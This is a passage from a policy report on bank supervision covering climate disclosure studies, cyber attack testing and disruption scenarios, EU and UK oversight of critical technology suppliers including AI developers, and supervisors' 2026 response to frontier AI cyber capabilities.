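Disclosure can reduce emissions when the polluter itself has to report. In 2013 the UK began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Benedikt Downar, Jürgen Ernstberger, Stefan Reichelstein and colleagues (2021) compared these companies with similar European ones. Both groups had already been reporting plant-level emissions to the EU's carbon market, so the researchers could measure emissions before and after the rule. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant loss of profit margin.

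Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Liang (2021) studied a US federal programme that publishes the emissions of power plants that emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year. Those plants, too, cut their emissions, reducing carbon dioxide per unit of electricity by 7%. But part of the reduction came from companies shifting emissions to smaller plants they owned, which did not have to report.

The evidence on prices is much less settled. Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk (2021) found that American companies with higher emissions earned higher stock returns, about 1.8 percentage points a year for a one-standard-deviation difference in direct emissions. That would fit the theory that investors who see a risk want a higher return for bearing it. Jitendra Aswani, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shiva Rajgopal (2024) re-examined the data and found the link only for emissions that a data company had estimated,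 not for those that companies had disclosed. They also found no link between returns and emissions relative to a company's size. The estimates closely followed financial characteristics such as sales. If they are right, some of what looked like a price for carbon risk came from the way the data company estimated missing emissions.

Companies also choose what to report. Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke (2022) trained a language model to classify statements in the annual reports of companies that supported the Task Force. They concluded that this support was mostly "cheap talk" and that companies tended to report less important information. Governance, for example, is easier to write about than the effect of a carbon tax on profits.

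Mariassunta Giannetti, Martina Jasova, Maria Loumioti and Caterina Mendicino compared banks' environmental disclosures with confidential euro-area loan records in *"Glossy green" banks* (2023). The banks that most emphasised the environment in their reports lent more to polluting companies than other banks did, without charging them higher interest, so the reports would have misled investors about which banks lent less to polluters. The loans did not seem to be paying for cleaner technology. The banks were reluctant to drop old customers, especially ones in financial difficulty.

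None of these studies tests whether disclosure made a bank safer. The stronger results come from rules that made firms publish specific figures, while general statements did not reliably predict what companies did. The Basel Committee's retreat from mandatory figures is therefore a greater loss than its retreat on governance and strategy.

### Europe cuts back

The EU has kept bank disclosure mandatory but now requires fewer companies to report the information banks use for it. An amending directive, Omnibus I, entered into force on 18 March 2026. According to DLA Piper's *EU Omnibus I Directive amending CSRD and CSDDD entered into force* (2026), it limits the CSRD to companies with more than 1,000 employees on average and more than €450m in turnover. The EBA cites a Commission estimate that about 10,000 companies will still have to report. The final law excludes the mid-sized companies that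 the ECB had wanted to keep in scope. Member states have until 19 March 2027 to write these changes into national law, according to Linklaters (2026).

The companies still covered will report less. On 3 July 2026 the Commission adopted revised reporting standards that cut the required data points by 60% and remove the optional ones. It kept double materiality despite pressure to follow the ISSB's purely financial approach (IPE). The European Parliament and the member states' governments then had two months, extendable by another two, to scrutinise the standards (Grant Thornton). The new standards are due to apply to financial years from 1 January 2027.

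Large banks would report 37% fewer data points on environmental, social and governance risks under final drafts that the EBA (2026) published on 22 June. According to Management Solutions' *Pillar 3 updates under CRR 3*, the drafts drop the Green Asset Ratio and exposures to the 20 most carbon-intensive companies from Pillar 3. A narrower form of the ratio remains under separate EU rules on green investment.

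At the same time, the drafts extend climate disclosure to every EU bank for the first time, as a 2024 law requires. The smallest banks would report 84% fewer data points than large banks, and the EBA would fill in and publish their figures using data those banks already give supervisors. The EBA expects the rules, once the Commission has adopted them, to apply from the end of 2026, and a year later for the smallest banks.

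More banks will therefore publish climate figures, while fewer of their borrowers will have to supply any. Omnibus I also limits the information that large companies can request for their CSRD reports from suppliers with fewer than 1,000 employees. That limit does not apply to Pillar 3, but the EBA has kept its templates within it and lets banks use estimates and outside data providers in certain cases. Banks will probably rely more on those providers' models for mid-sized borrowers' emissions figures, and the models may have the weaknesses that Aswani and colleagues found.

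## Cyber risk: attack tests and disruption scenarios

Climate disclosure lets outsiders see where a bank is weak, but publishing the gaps in a bank's computer defences would help attackers break in. Supervisors therefore keep most of what they learn about those defences private. They have banks hire professionals to attack the banks' own systems, and they ask managers what they would do if a payment system stopped.

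### An easier fit than climate change

Attacks on banks are frequent enough that supervisors can learn from recent incidents and don't need scenarios that run to 2050. *Enhancing banks’ resilience against cyber threats* (Tuominen, 2024) cites the International Monetary Fund's finding that attacks on banks have almost doubled since before the pandemic.

The bank also bears much of the damage from a cyber attack, and bears it quickly. If thieves move customers' money tonight, the bank may have to refund it this week, so Carney's horizon problem hardly arises. The argument over mandates that weakened American climate supervision hardly arises either, because keeping a bank able to operate is part of what prudential supervision is for. Supervisors can also test the defences directly, since a bank can pay someone to try its passwords, whereas nobody can test a mortgage book by exposing it to 3.3°C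 of warming.

Banks still have a reason to spend too little on security. An attacker who gets into one bank may use it to reach others, and the first bank doesn't pay for the others' losses. Suppose a £10m upgrade would save a bank £6m in expected losses and save the banks connected to it another £8m. The upgrade would save the system £14m, but the bank that paid for it would end up £4m worse off. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) treats this spillover as the main reason for supervisors to get involved.

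Capital does little for a bank whose systems have stopped. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble getting at their money. TSB did not return to normal service until December. Its CET1 ratio was close to 20% that year, far above the minimum. The capital could absorb the cost of compensation, but it couldn't make anybody's online banking work. (Nobody had attacked TSB. To a customer locked out of an account, the difference would have been hard to see.)

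Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025) made the same point to banks on behalf of the Bank of England in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, writing that capital "does not mitigate the impacts of operational disruption".

Money can still limit the damage to other firms. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* lists a November 2023 attack on ICBC Financial Services, an American broker-dealer owned by a Chinese bank. Reuters reported that the broker-dealer temporarily owed BNY Mellon $9bn after the attack, and that its parent put in capital to help repay the debt. The capital protected BNY Mellon, but the broker-dealer still had to rebuild its systems.

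### Hiring the attackers

The UK's main attack test is CBEST, which turned ten in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). CBEST uses threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers a particular firm is likely to face. The Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, choose which important firms should take part.

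The firm under test hires two kinds of specialist from accredited companies. Threat intelligence specialists work out which groups might attack the firm and how, based on what those groups have done elsewhere and what an outsider could learn about the firm and its staff. They choose scenarios that are severe but plausible for the firm's important services. Penetration testers then try to carry out these scenarios on the firm's live systems. Only a few people inside the firm know about the test, so its defenders respond as they would to a real intruder. Afterwards, the firm plans how to fix the weaknesses the testers found, and its supervisors monitor the work.

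The firm and its regulators see the full results. Before 2023, nobody else saw any of them, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus* (2023), but the regulators now publish an anonymised summary each year.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* covers 13 tests, in which the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, a deceived employee or a malicious insider. Most of the weaknesses were mundane, such as missing security updates, accounts with more access than they needed and passwords left in spreadsheets. Some helpdesks barely checked who was calling. Poorly tuned monitoring missed attacks in their early stages, and intruders could move between systems at firms that had not separated their networks.

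Firms had also rated their own handling of threat intelligence, and the scores were above target in every area. But a firm can understand its attackers well and still leave a password in a spreadsheet, and a questionnaire about threat intelligence would not have revealed that.

The same basic failings keep appearing. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) already stressed basic security practices "again". This may be less damning than it looks for a programme that has run for over a decade, because different firms take the test each year and a tester needs only one forgotten machine among thousands. It would be more useful to know how often retested firms still have the weaknesses they had the first time, but the 2025 summary gives no such figure.

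The European counterpart is TIBER-EU, a common framework that the ECB and national central banks published in 2018. Testing under it was generally voluntary. Danish institutions, for example, began volunteering in 2019, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a seminar for officials and financial firms. EU law now requires certain banks to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, and by March 2026 about 80 banking groups had received notice. According to McCaul (2024), then a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, the ECB reviews which banks have to be tested, validates the scope of each test, attests that the test took place and follows up on the findings. The bank still commissions the test, but banks that the ECB supervises directly must use outside testers.

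### How long a payment can wait

An attack test shows whether intruders can get into a firm's systems. British supervisors also look at what happens after a break-in, as part of operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep providing important services through disruption or restore them in time. They use a numerical limit called an impact tolerance, which is the longest or largest disruption to an important service that they or the firm judge tolerable. Each firm sets tolerances for its own important services, and British firms had until March 2025 to show they could stay within them in severe but plausible scenarios.

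The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks after the stability of the financial system, has also set a payments tolerance for the system as a whole. It decided in March 2021 that the system should be able to complete payments by the end of the day they are due.

A bank might discover at 2pm that an intruder has changed the account numbers on some of the 200,000 payments it has to make that day. Restoring clean data and checking it would take 16 hours, but the bank's tolerance for disruption runs out at midnight. Sending every payment would give some of the money to thieves, while sending none would delay wages and cause house purchases to fall through. The bank could instead check the most urgent payments by hand, send them through another payment system and extend overdrafts to customers who are still waiting, but only if it already knows which payments are urgent and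 has tested the other system.

The Bank's 2022 cyber stress test used a similar scenario. In it, an attacker helped by an insider altered payee data at two firms at once to redirect retail payments, and the firms discovered this outside business hours. The Bank invited large and small firms to a voluntary desktop exercise with no pass mark. It assumed the attack had succeeded, so the exercise didn't test the firms' preventive controls.

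Breeden and Mackinnon (2023), in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, urged firms to check that their fallback systems had enough capacity and to write tools in advance for separating good data from bad. They also wanted the industry to agree on who could make decisions at night or on a weekend, and to prepare public messages before an incident. They mentioned emergency cash and longer overdrafts as ways to keep the public calm while payments were late.

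The test also led the Committee to revise the tolerance in March 2023. It reinforced the Committee's view that rushing to meet the deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it, for instance if a bank sent out corrupted payments. It also suggested that a firm might be unable to restore its service until something it depended on, such as a central payment system, had recovered. The revised tolerance allows for both cases, and the Committee expects firms to prepare ways of limiting the damage from a delay. The revision is sensible, but it makes the standard harder to enforce, because a bank that misses the deadline can now argue that waiting was the responsible choice.

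### Firms that disconnect to protect themselves

The 2024 test moved to wholesale markets and covered settlement, the step after a trade in which securities and money change hands. Participants worked through a suspected attack on settlement data, then a confirmed one, then a longer one. They included large general banks and specialist banks, with insurers and building societies acting as customers.

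Mackinnon and Benjamin judged that the participants had mature plans for response and recovery, but that most lacked a mature understanding of the Committee's tolerance and of how their own decisions could turn a disruption into a financial crisis. Some participants chose to process no transactions during the outage, because anything they sent would make the records harder to reconcile later. Others thought the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting one customer's payment ahead of another's. The FCA replied that a firm was more likely to break those rules by rigidly processing payments in the order they arrived. Without the test, banks might have discovered that misunderstanding only during a real attack.

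Disconnection was a harder problem. When one firm reports an attack, the others can cut their links to it. This stops the infection from spreading, but it also stops payments, including any the firm might have handled manually. Reconnecting takes longer because each firm wants outside assurance that it is safe, and participants acknowledged that getting this assurance might take longer than the payments tolerance allows. Payments can therefore still be late even if each firm acts prudently. Similarly, banks in the 2021 climate exercise planned to withdraw credit without considering that their competitors would do the same.

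Late settlement also leaves customers short of cash they were counting on. The banks in the test could lend to them, but didn't know enough about their customers' finances to say whether the banks could meet the demand for long. Customers who can't borrow may have to sell assets quickly, which can spread the disruption to other markets.

The Bank of England is running a third test in 2026, on the failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers, and plans to publish the findings in summer 2027, according to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. Participation is still voluntary.

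### The ECB's test of 109 banks

The ECB made its 2024 test compulsory and assessed each bank individually. In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All 109 banks answered a 395-item questionnaire and sent in supporting documents. The ECB examined 28 of them more closely. Those banks had to actually recover their IT systems and prove that the recovery had worked, and supervisors visited them.

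The ECB (2024) tested whether banks could activate their crisis plans, work out which services the attack would affect, find workarounds and restore data from backups. It concluded that banks had response and recovery frameworks but needed to improve them. Its recommendations covered business continuity, backups and outside suppliers, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024). Claims Journal (2024) carried a blunter Bloomberg report that several lenders showed material weaknesses in how they responded.

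The ECB named no banks and ruled out any effect on its capital guidance. But the findings went into its yearly review of each bank, and a bank with serious deficiencies could later face a higher Pillar 2 requirement.

### Four hours to report

Much of this has been a legal duty in the EU since 17 January 2025 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The act makes a bank's board ultimately responsible for technology risk. The bank must identify the systems behind its critical functions, test them every year, keep backups and maintain a register of its technology suppliers. Regulators now directly oversee the most important suppliers.

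DORA also sets deadlines for reporting major incidents. An outage of more than two hours in a critical service generally counts as major if it affects more than a tenth of the service's customers. The bank must send its supervisor a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the fuller one.

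After four hours, the bank may well be wrong about the cause. But if three banks report similar faults on the same afternoon, a supervisor can suspect a shared supplier and warn others before any of the three has finished investigating. In 2021, American regulators adopted a rule that gives banks 36 hours to report.

A public representative at the Eurofi seminar complained that firms often report the same cyber incident to several authorities in slightly different formats, and welcomed EU plans to streamline the reporting.

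Officials at the seminar thought DORA partly codified what the ECB had been doing for years. The change was therefore modest for large banks, and a Latvian official expected it to mainly affect smaller and non-bank firms that had done less. But unlike the American climate principles, DORA is binding law that applies directly in every member state. A new head of supervision at the ECB could not drop it, and repealing it would take new legislation.

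### Evidence of less harm

The best evidence that tests change what banks do comes from the ECB's 2024 exercise. Abidi and colleagues, three of whom work at the ECB, used confidential data to ask whether supervisors' attention alone makes banks spend more on security. The exercise suited this question because it carried no automatic capital penalty and the ECB did not publish individual banks' results.

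The researchers predicted each bank's security spending in 2020 and 2021 from its risks, staffing, finances and other characteristics. They labelled as laggards the half of the banks that spent least relative to this prediction. They then compared how the two groups' spending changed after March 2023, when the ECB first announced the test. Average spending across all banks rose by about 45%, and the laggards' spending rose by 81% relative to the others. For example, if the other banks had raised their spending by 10%, the laggards would have roughly doubled theirs. Most of the response came from the laggards that supervisors had pressed hardest during the test.

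The 81% may well be too high. A bank that happened to spend little in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because it had just finished a large project, would count as a laggard and would probably have spent more later anyway. The researchers found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before the announcement, but they had only three earlier years of data and had used two of them to pick the laggards. Banks were also preparing for DORA at the time, and those furthest behind had the most to do. The researchers checked several rival explanations and still attribute the effect to the test. The stronger response among closely questioned banks is harder to explain away, although supervisors presumably had more questions for banks with bigger gaps.

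More spending is useful only if it reduces harm. The study also gives averages for the whole sample before and after the announcement:

| Measure | 2019–21 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful cyberattacks | 100 | 87 |
| Losses from cyberattacks | 100 | 45 |
| Time to detect an incident | 100 | 94 |
| Time to recover | 100 | 148 |

The 55% fall in losses is weak evidence of improvement because a few very large incidents account for much of the total. On a rough calculation from the spread of losses in the study, a change this big would occur by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had improved. The other changes are weaker evidence still. Recovery, which the ECB was testing, took longer on average, and the researchers link this to more sophisticated attacks. The figures also have no comparison group, since every bank in the sample took the test.

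Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues also find, in *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, that laggards later reported fewer significant incidents than other banks. They say this is consistent with real improvement, but that banks' incentives to report may also have changed. The number of critical systems past the end of their supported life fell by about 41% across the sector, which is a more solid sign of progress because old, unpatched software is easier to exploit.

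No cyberattack has yet caused a financial crisis. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) reported that no operational incident had yet had a material effect on financial stability. This record is reassuring about ordinary attacks but proves little about rare, severe ones. If the chance of a systemic attack were the same every year, ten years without one would still be compatible with an annual probability as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. An industry speaker at the Eurofi seminar said that the first major incident would be DORA's decisive test.

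### One firm at a time

CBEST and the European attack tests examine firms separately, so they can miss a danger to all of them. Suppose each of ten banks has a 95% chance of recovering from a certain attack within its tolerance. If their failures are independent, the chance that five or more fail is about 1 in 16,000. But if all ten rely on the same backup software, and the 5% is the chance that this software has a fatal flaw, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all ten fail at once. Estimating each bank's odds separately would give 95% in both cases.

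A Danish official at the Eurofi seminar acknowledged that DORA strengthens individual institutions but does not guarantee that critical services continue across the sector. Denmark has looked for single points of failure in its financial system, and in December 2025 it published recommendations for extra safety nets. The Bank of England's disruption tests partly cover this gap, since several firms work through the same event. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, still thought the tests would probably need to put more weight on many firms failing at once (Bailey 2026). The Bank is also considering AI scenarios for CBEST, according to UK Finance (2026).

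Attackers also change their methods between tests. Threat intelligence covers what known groups have done so far, and a bank tested every three years could face several new techniques before its next test. A speaker from a large technology provider told the Eurofi seminar that attacks which once took weeks to prepare now take days. The provider has an interest in saying so because it sells security services, but it is plausible that preparation times are falling. Testers also have to avoid damaging the bank's live systems, which a real attacker may want to destroy.

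Banks can respond by fixing flaws faster, but rushed fixes can also cause disruption. An official at the same seminar said that changes to IT systems were linked to 38% of the major incidents banks reported. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, with no attacker involved.

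## Oversight of the technology companies that banks depend on

Many companies that don't need a banking licence, including CrowdStrike and Amazon, can stop a bank from working. Financial Institutions News reported that in October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centre hub in northern Virginia restricted access to Lloyds Banking Group's online services and the London Stock Exchange Group's data. British supervisors could question Lloyds about its backup plans, but they did not yet oversee Amazon's cloud business.

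The EU and the UK now directly oversee some of these companies as critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms. American agencies have had a related power since 1962. If banks came to rely on a frontier developer, these powers would let supervisors check that its service was dependable but give them very little say over the AI it builds.

### What contracts leave out

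Supervisors have traditionally dealt with suppliers through the bank. A bank remains responsible for work it outsources, and European and British rules require its important contracts with suppliers to give both the bank and its supervisor audit and access rights. This works reasonably well with a small software company that needs the bank's business. But a regional lender that spends £2m a year with one of the largest cloud companies has little bargaining power and usually has to accept terms close to the standard ones.

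Even a generous contract covers only one customer's service. Suppose forty banks run their payments on the same cloud, and each plans to move to the second-largest supplier if it fails. Each plan may look sound, but the second supplier may have room for only ten banks. A supervisor who reviews the contracts one at a time could easily miss this.

AI can make the chain of suppliers longer. A bank may buy customer-service software from one company, which relies on another company's model running in a third company's data centre. The bank has a contract only with the software company. If the bank's supervisor is unhappy with the model, the supervisor can order the bank to stop using the software, but that may disrupt customers more than the original problem did.

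### The European regime

DORA lets the EU's banking authority (the EBA) and its counterparts for insurance and securities markets jointly designate technology providers as critical. They start from financial firms' registers of suppliers and consider how badly a large failure at a supplier would damage financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. A supplier can object before the authorities decide, and one they leave out can ask to be included.

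One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. The overseer can demand documents, open investigations, inspect premises and recommend changes, for instance to security or the use of subcontractors. The supplier then has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't.

If a supplier withholds information or blocks an inspection, the lead overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with €100bn in annual turnover, the maximum is about €2.7m a day, or €500m over six months. But the penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that hands over its documents and then rejects the overseer's recommendations. In that case the overseer can publicise the refusal, and as a last resort the banks' supervisors can order the banks to suspend or stop using the service.

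The authorities designated 19 companies on 18 November 2025, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, IT companies such as IBM, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services, the financial data providers Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group, and the telecoms companies Orange and Deutsche Telekom. It does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

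Some of the listed companies are EU subsidiaries of American groups, and regulators' control over the cloud providers could still be limited, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026). DORA allows inspections outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authorities don't object. An AI developer's Irish subsidiary might sign all its European contracts while the engineers and most of the records stay in California.

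### The British and American powers

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury has to consider how much financial firms' essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. It normally waits for a recommendation from a financial regulator but can act without one (HM Treasury, 2024).

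The supplier gets three months to make its case, and the Treasury then has up to three more to decide, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. The Treasury also tells the supplier which of its services are material, because stricter rules apply to those.

The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA share oversight. Under their rules, a designated supplier must manage the risks to its critical services, including risks from its own suppliers and from changes to its systems. It must test how it would cope with severe but plausible disruption, assess itself regularly, and tell regulators and customers about major incidents. The British regulators can publicly censure a supplier that breaks the rules and restrict or ban its sales to financial firms, but unlike the EU authorities, they cannot fine it.

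The first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the four companies, which are European or British subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Wraight's (2026) *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. BlackRock is on the list because it supplies other financial institutions with investment software called Aladdin. The Treasury expects the total to stay small.

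American regulators have an older power, which they can use without a minister first designating a supplier as critical. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank has another company perform certain services for it, federal regulators can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The act was written for bookkeeping and cheque sorting, but it also covers "similar functions", and regulators have used it to examine modern technology suppliers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia that April. Regulators could therefore examine a frontier developer that processes a bank's data.

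But American coverage has a gap, because the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, lost a similar power at the end of 2001. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, repeated in a 2025 report on AI in finance that Congress should consider restoring it.

### What designation would reach at a frontier developer

Suppose the Treasury designated a developer whose model many British banks used to screen payments for fraud. Regulators could make the developer show how quickly it could restore the model after an outage, and could ask how it handles updates. Developers often retire old models, and a bank that has checked one version may find that the replacement blocks different payments. The rules on system changes and on ending a service would give regulators grounds to demand proper notice.

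Most decisions about training would fall outside the regulators' authority. If someone had tampered with the training data so that the model let certain frauds through, the service to banks would be unreliable and regulators could investigate. But they couldn't stop the developer from training a more capable model on the grounds that it might help somebody build a biological weapon, because that danger doesn't depend on how reliably the model serves banks. The July statement announcing the first oversight, the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), limits that oversight to "the resilience of the services they provide to UK financial firms".

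Internal use of unreleased models is less clear-cut. A developer might let an unreleased model manage some of the same computers that serve its banking customers. If the model could bring those computers down or leak the banks' data, it would threaten the service, and regulators could presumably require safeguards. The developer could meet that requirement by moving the banks' service to separate computers and continuing to use the model on the rest. This reading is an inference from rules that regulators wrote mainly to address outages and cyberattacks.

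The regime probably doesn't cover misuse by the developer's other customers, even when a bank is the victim. If a criminal with an ordinary subscription uses the model to break into a bank, the fraud-screening service that the developer sells to banks may still have worked normally. Regulators can press the bank to improve its defences and ask the developer for help, but their powers over the developer concern the services it sells to financial firms, not the criminal's subscription. The same limit applies if the criminal attacks a hospital.

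Google Cloud EMEA Limited, which is on both the EU and UK lists, belongs to the same group as Google DeepMind, the developer of the Gemini models. The Treasury says that British oversight covers the systemic services a company provides to the financial sector and excludes its wider operations. Designating the cloud company has therefore given the Bank of England no say over how Google DeepMind trains Gemini.

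Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be even harder for regulators to oversee. A bank that runs such a model on its own computers may receive no continuing service from the developer, so regulators could oversee only the bank's use of it.

The sanctions also have less force than the threat to revoke a bank's licence. A developer that earned 2% of its revenue from British financial firms would lose that 2% if it were completely banned from serving them, while a bank that loses its licence has to stop taking deposits. The ban would also cause the disruption that the regime is meant to prevent if banks had no substitute ready.

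The day after the second round of designations, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which points out that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It lists what is missing, including statutory access to models, controls on training and internal use, and a power to halt deployment. On the reading above, designating a developer would provide none of these, apart from some access to information about the service that banks use.

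### The argument over designating AI companies

The dispute between Parliament and the Treasury was mostly about delay. The British regime came into force on 1 January 2025, but ten months later the Treasury had designated no suppliers. At a hearing on 4 November 2025, Treasury officials and the minister Lucy Rigby were accused of misstating how their own law worked (Gerace, 2025, *UK finance ministry puzzles lawmakers over workings of critical third parties law*). Members of the House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted to know why the process was so slow when several suppliers had already said they expected designation.

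In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the Treasury Committee demanded that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. It also wanted the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee to make a formal recommendation if the Treasury kept delaying.

The government's reply, published on 16 April, did not include that commitment. Rigby said the Treasury expected to make its first decisions in 2026 but would not name the companies it was considering, to protect the integrity of the process. The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia" and that "the powers offered by the Critical Third Parties Regime are sitting unused" (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

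The July and November designations addressed much of the complaint about delay. Whether they met the Committee's demand depends on which companies count as major AI providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, including models developed by other companies. But none of the nine designated companies is a specialist AI developer, so OpenAI and Anthropic remain outside the British regime.

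The Treasury has a reasonable case for leaving them out so far. The legal test is whether a supplier's failure could threaten the financial system, and a model can be extremely capable without many banks depending on it. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the Committee that an AI provider could in principle qualify. But her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) also reported that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk.

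She added that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". If designation takes six months and the Treasury starts only once banks depend on a developer, the banks will be without this protection for at least six months. The Treasury could reduce the delay by collecting evidence now on banks' use of AI models, including models they get through another supplier.

### Whether designation is worth the trouble

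The best argument for designating a developer is that one regulator could see a shared weakness that forty banks would each miss. The regulator could ask how many of them use the same model for the same task, and whether the developer could support them all in an emergency. It would also hear about a serious failure directly from the developer, rather than piecing it together from the banks' reports. Bailey told the Committee in July that the threat from frontier AI made it more important to put the regime into practice, but warned that some significant technology suppliers might still fall below the threshold.

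Critics worry that banks will treat designation as an official endorsement. A bank might then check a designated supplier less carefully, or choose it over a smaller rival and so add to the concentration that first worried regulators. The government has tried to prevent this. In a July letter, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), the minister Rachel Blake said that designation implied no judgement on a company's quality, security or reliability. The regulators' rules also forbid suppliers from presenting designation as an endorsement.

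The line is hard to enforce. When the Treasury announced the November designations, Form3's chief legal officer welcomed the regime and also described how the company runs its services across several cloud providers. Both statements were proper, but a bank choosing a payments supplier could easily connect them. Still, this objection seems fairly weak, because banks remain legally responsible for checking their suppliers and most already know that Amazon and Microsoft are important.

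Overlapping supervision is a more practical problem. Five of the nine groups on the British list were also on the EU's 2025 list, and American regulators can also examine their work for banks. Financial Institutions News' *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee* reports that the biggest AI providers told the committee they expected to be designated but warned about duplicated regulation. Some others did not expect designation. A developer with an outage might have to explain it to several authorities while its engineers are still trying to fix it.

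British and EU regulators signed a memorandum in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech*, 2026). They could usefully go further by accepting the same incident report and sharing the results of the same recovery test. Neither step would require a common rulebook.

A shortage of expertise is harder to fix. Financial regulators know how to ask whether a data centre has a backup, but judging whether a new model will behave reliably in a bank's payment system takes different skills. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has more of those skills and already works with the Bank of England. But it is not a regulator, and developers give it access voluntarily. The Bank could ask the Institute to help examine a designated developer's service to banks. However,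 a developer might become less willing to show the Institute its unreleased models if it thought the findings would reach a regulator.

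## How bank supervisors took up frontier AI in 2026

In its January report, the Treasury Committee called for the designation of AI and cloud companies and wrote that the Bank of England and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing". By the end of November, the Bank had announced a frontier AI scenario for 2027. Almost six years passed between Carney's speech on climate and the launch of the Bank's climate exercise. Supervisors moved faster on AI largely because a model released in April created a cyber problem, and they already had tools for cyber problems.

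### From "wait and see" to Mythos

The Committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden rejected the charge in her reply of 1 April. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank was instead using scenario analysis to check that its existing tests were broad enough, and was working to add AI to its cyber tests. She listed four areas to watch: the changing cyber threat, banks' use of AI in their core decisions, the use of AI in financial markets, and banks' reliance on AI suppliers.

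That month Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to trusted partners only. The model could find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them with little human help. By 22 May Anthropic had used it to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

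The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and its closest rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In one challenge, GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to figure out how a piece of software worked, which would take a human expert about 12 hours. Recent models also completed both of the Institute's harder simulated attacks on company networks, which no earlier model had managed. Nobody was defending those networks, so the Bank did not conclude in July that a model could reliably break into a well-protected bank.

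Bailey later said that AI had been "a very big issue for us in terms of cyber" since the spring, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In a survey the Bank ran before the newest models appeared, 82% of respondents already put cyberattack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system. Mythos made this familiar risk more urgent, and nobody had to argue about whether it belonged in a supervisor's mandate.

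In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury said in a joint statement that boards should understand frontier AI well enough to direct spending, and that firms should be able to fix many more flaws, and fix them faster, including those in third-party software. The authorities also encouraged firms to consider automated defences that could keep pace with AI-driven attacks, as RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* (2026) reports. These steps were part of the existing operational resilience framework and were not new rules, despite the article's headline.

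The Bank told firms in July not to treat frontier AI as a minor extension of the existing cyber threat. On 9 July, two days after endorsing the joint statement again, Bailey wrote to the Committee that frontier AI raises the bar for what counts as a "severe but plausible" scenario. He did not add requirements, but British firms already have to stay within their impact tolerances in such scenarios. If supervisors now count a faster and wider attack as plausible, firms face a harder test under the same rule.

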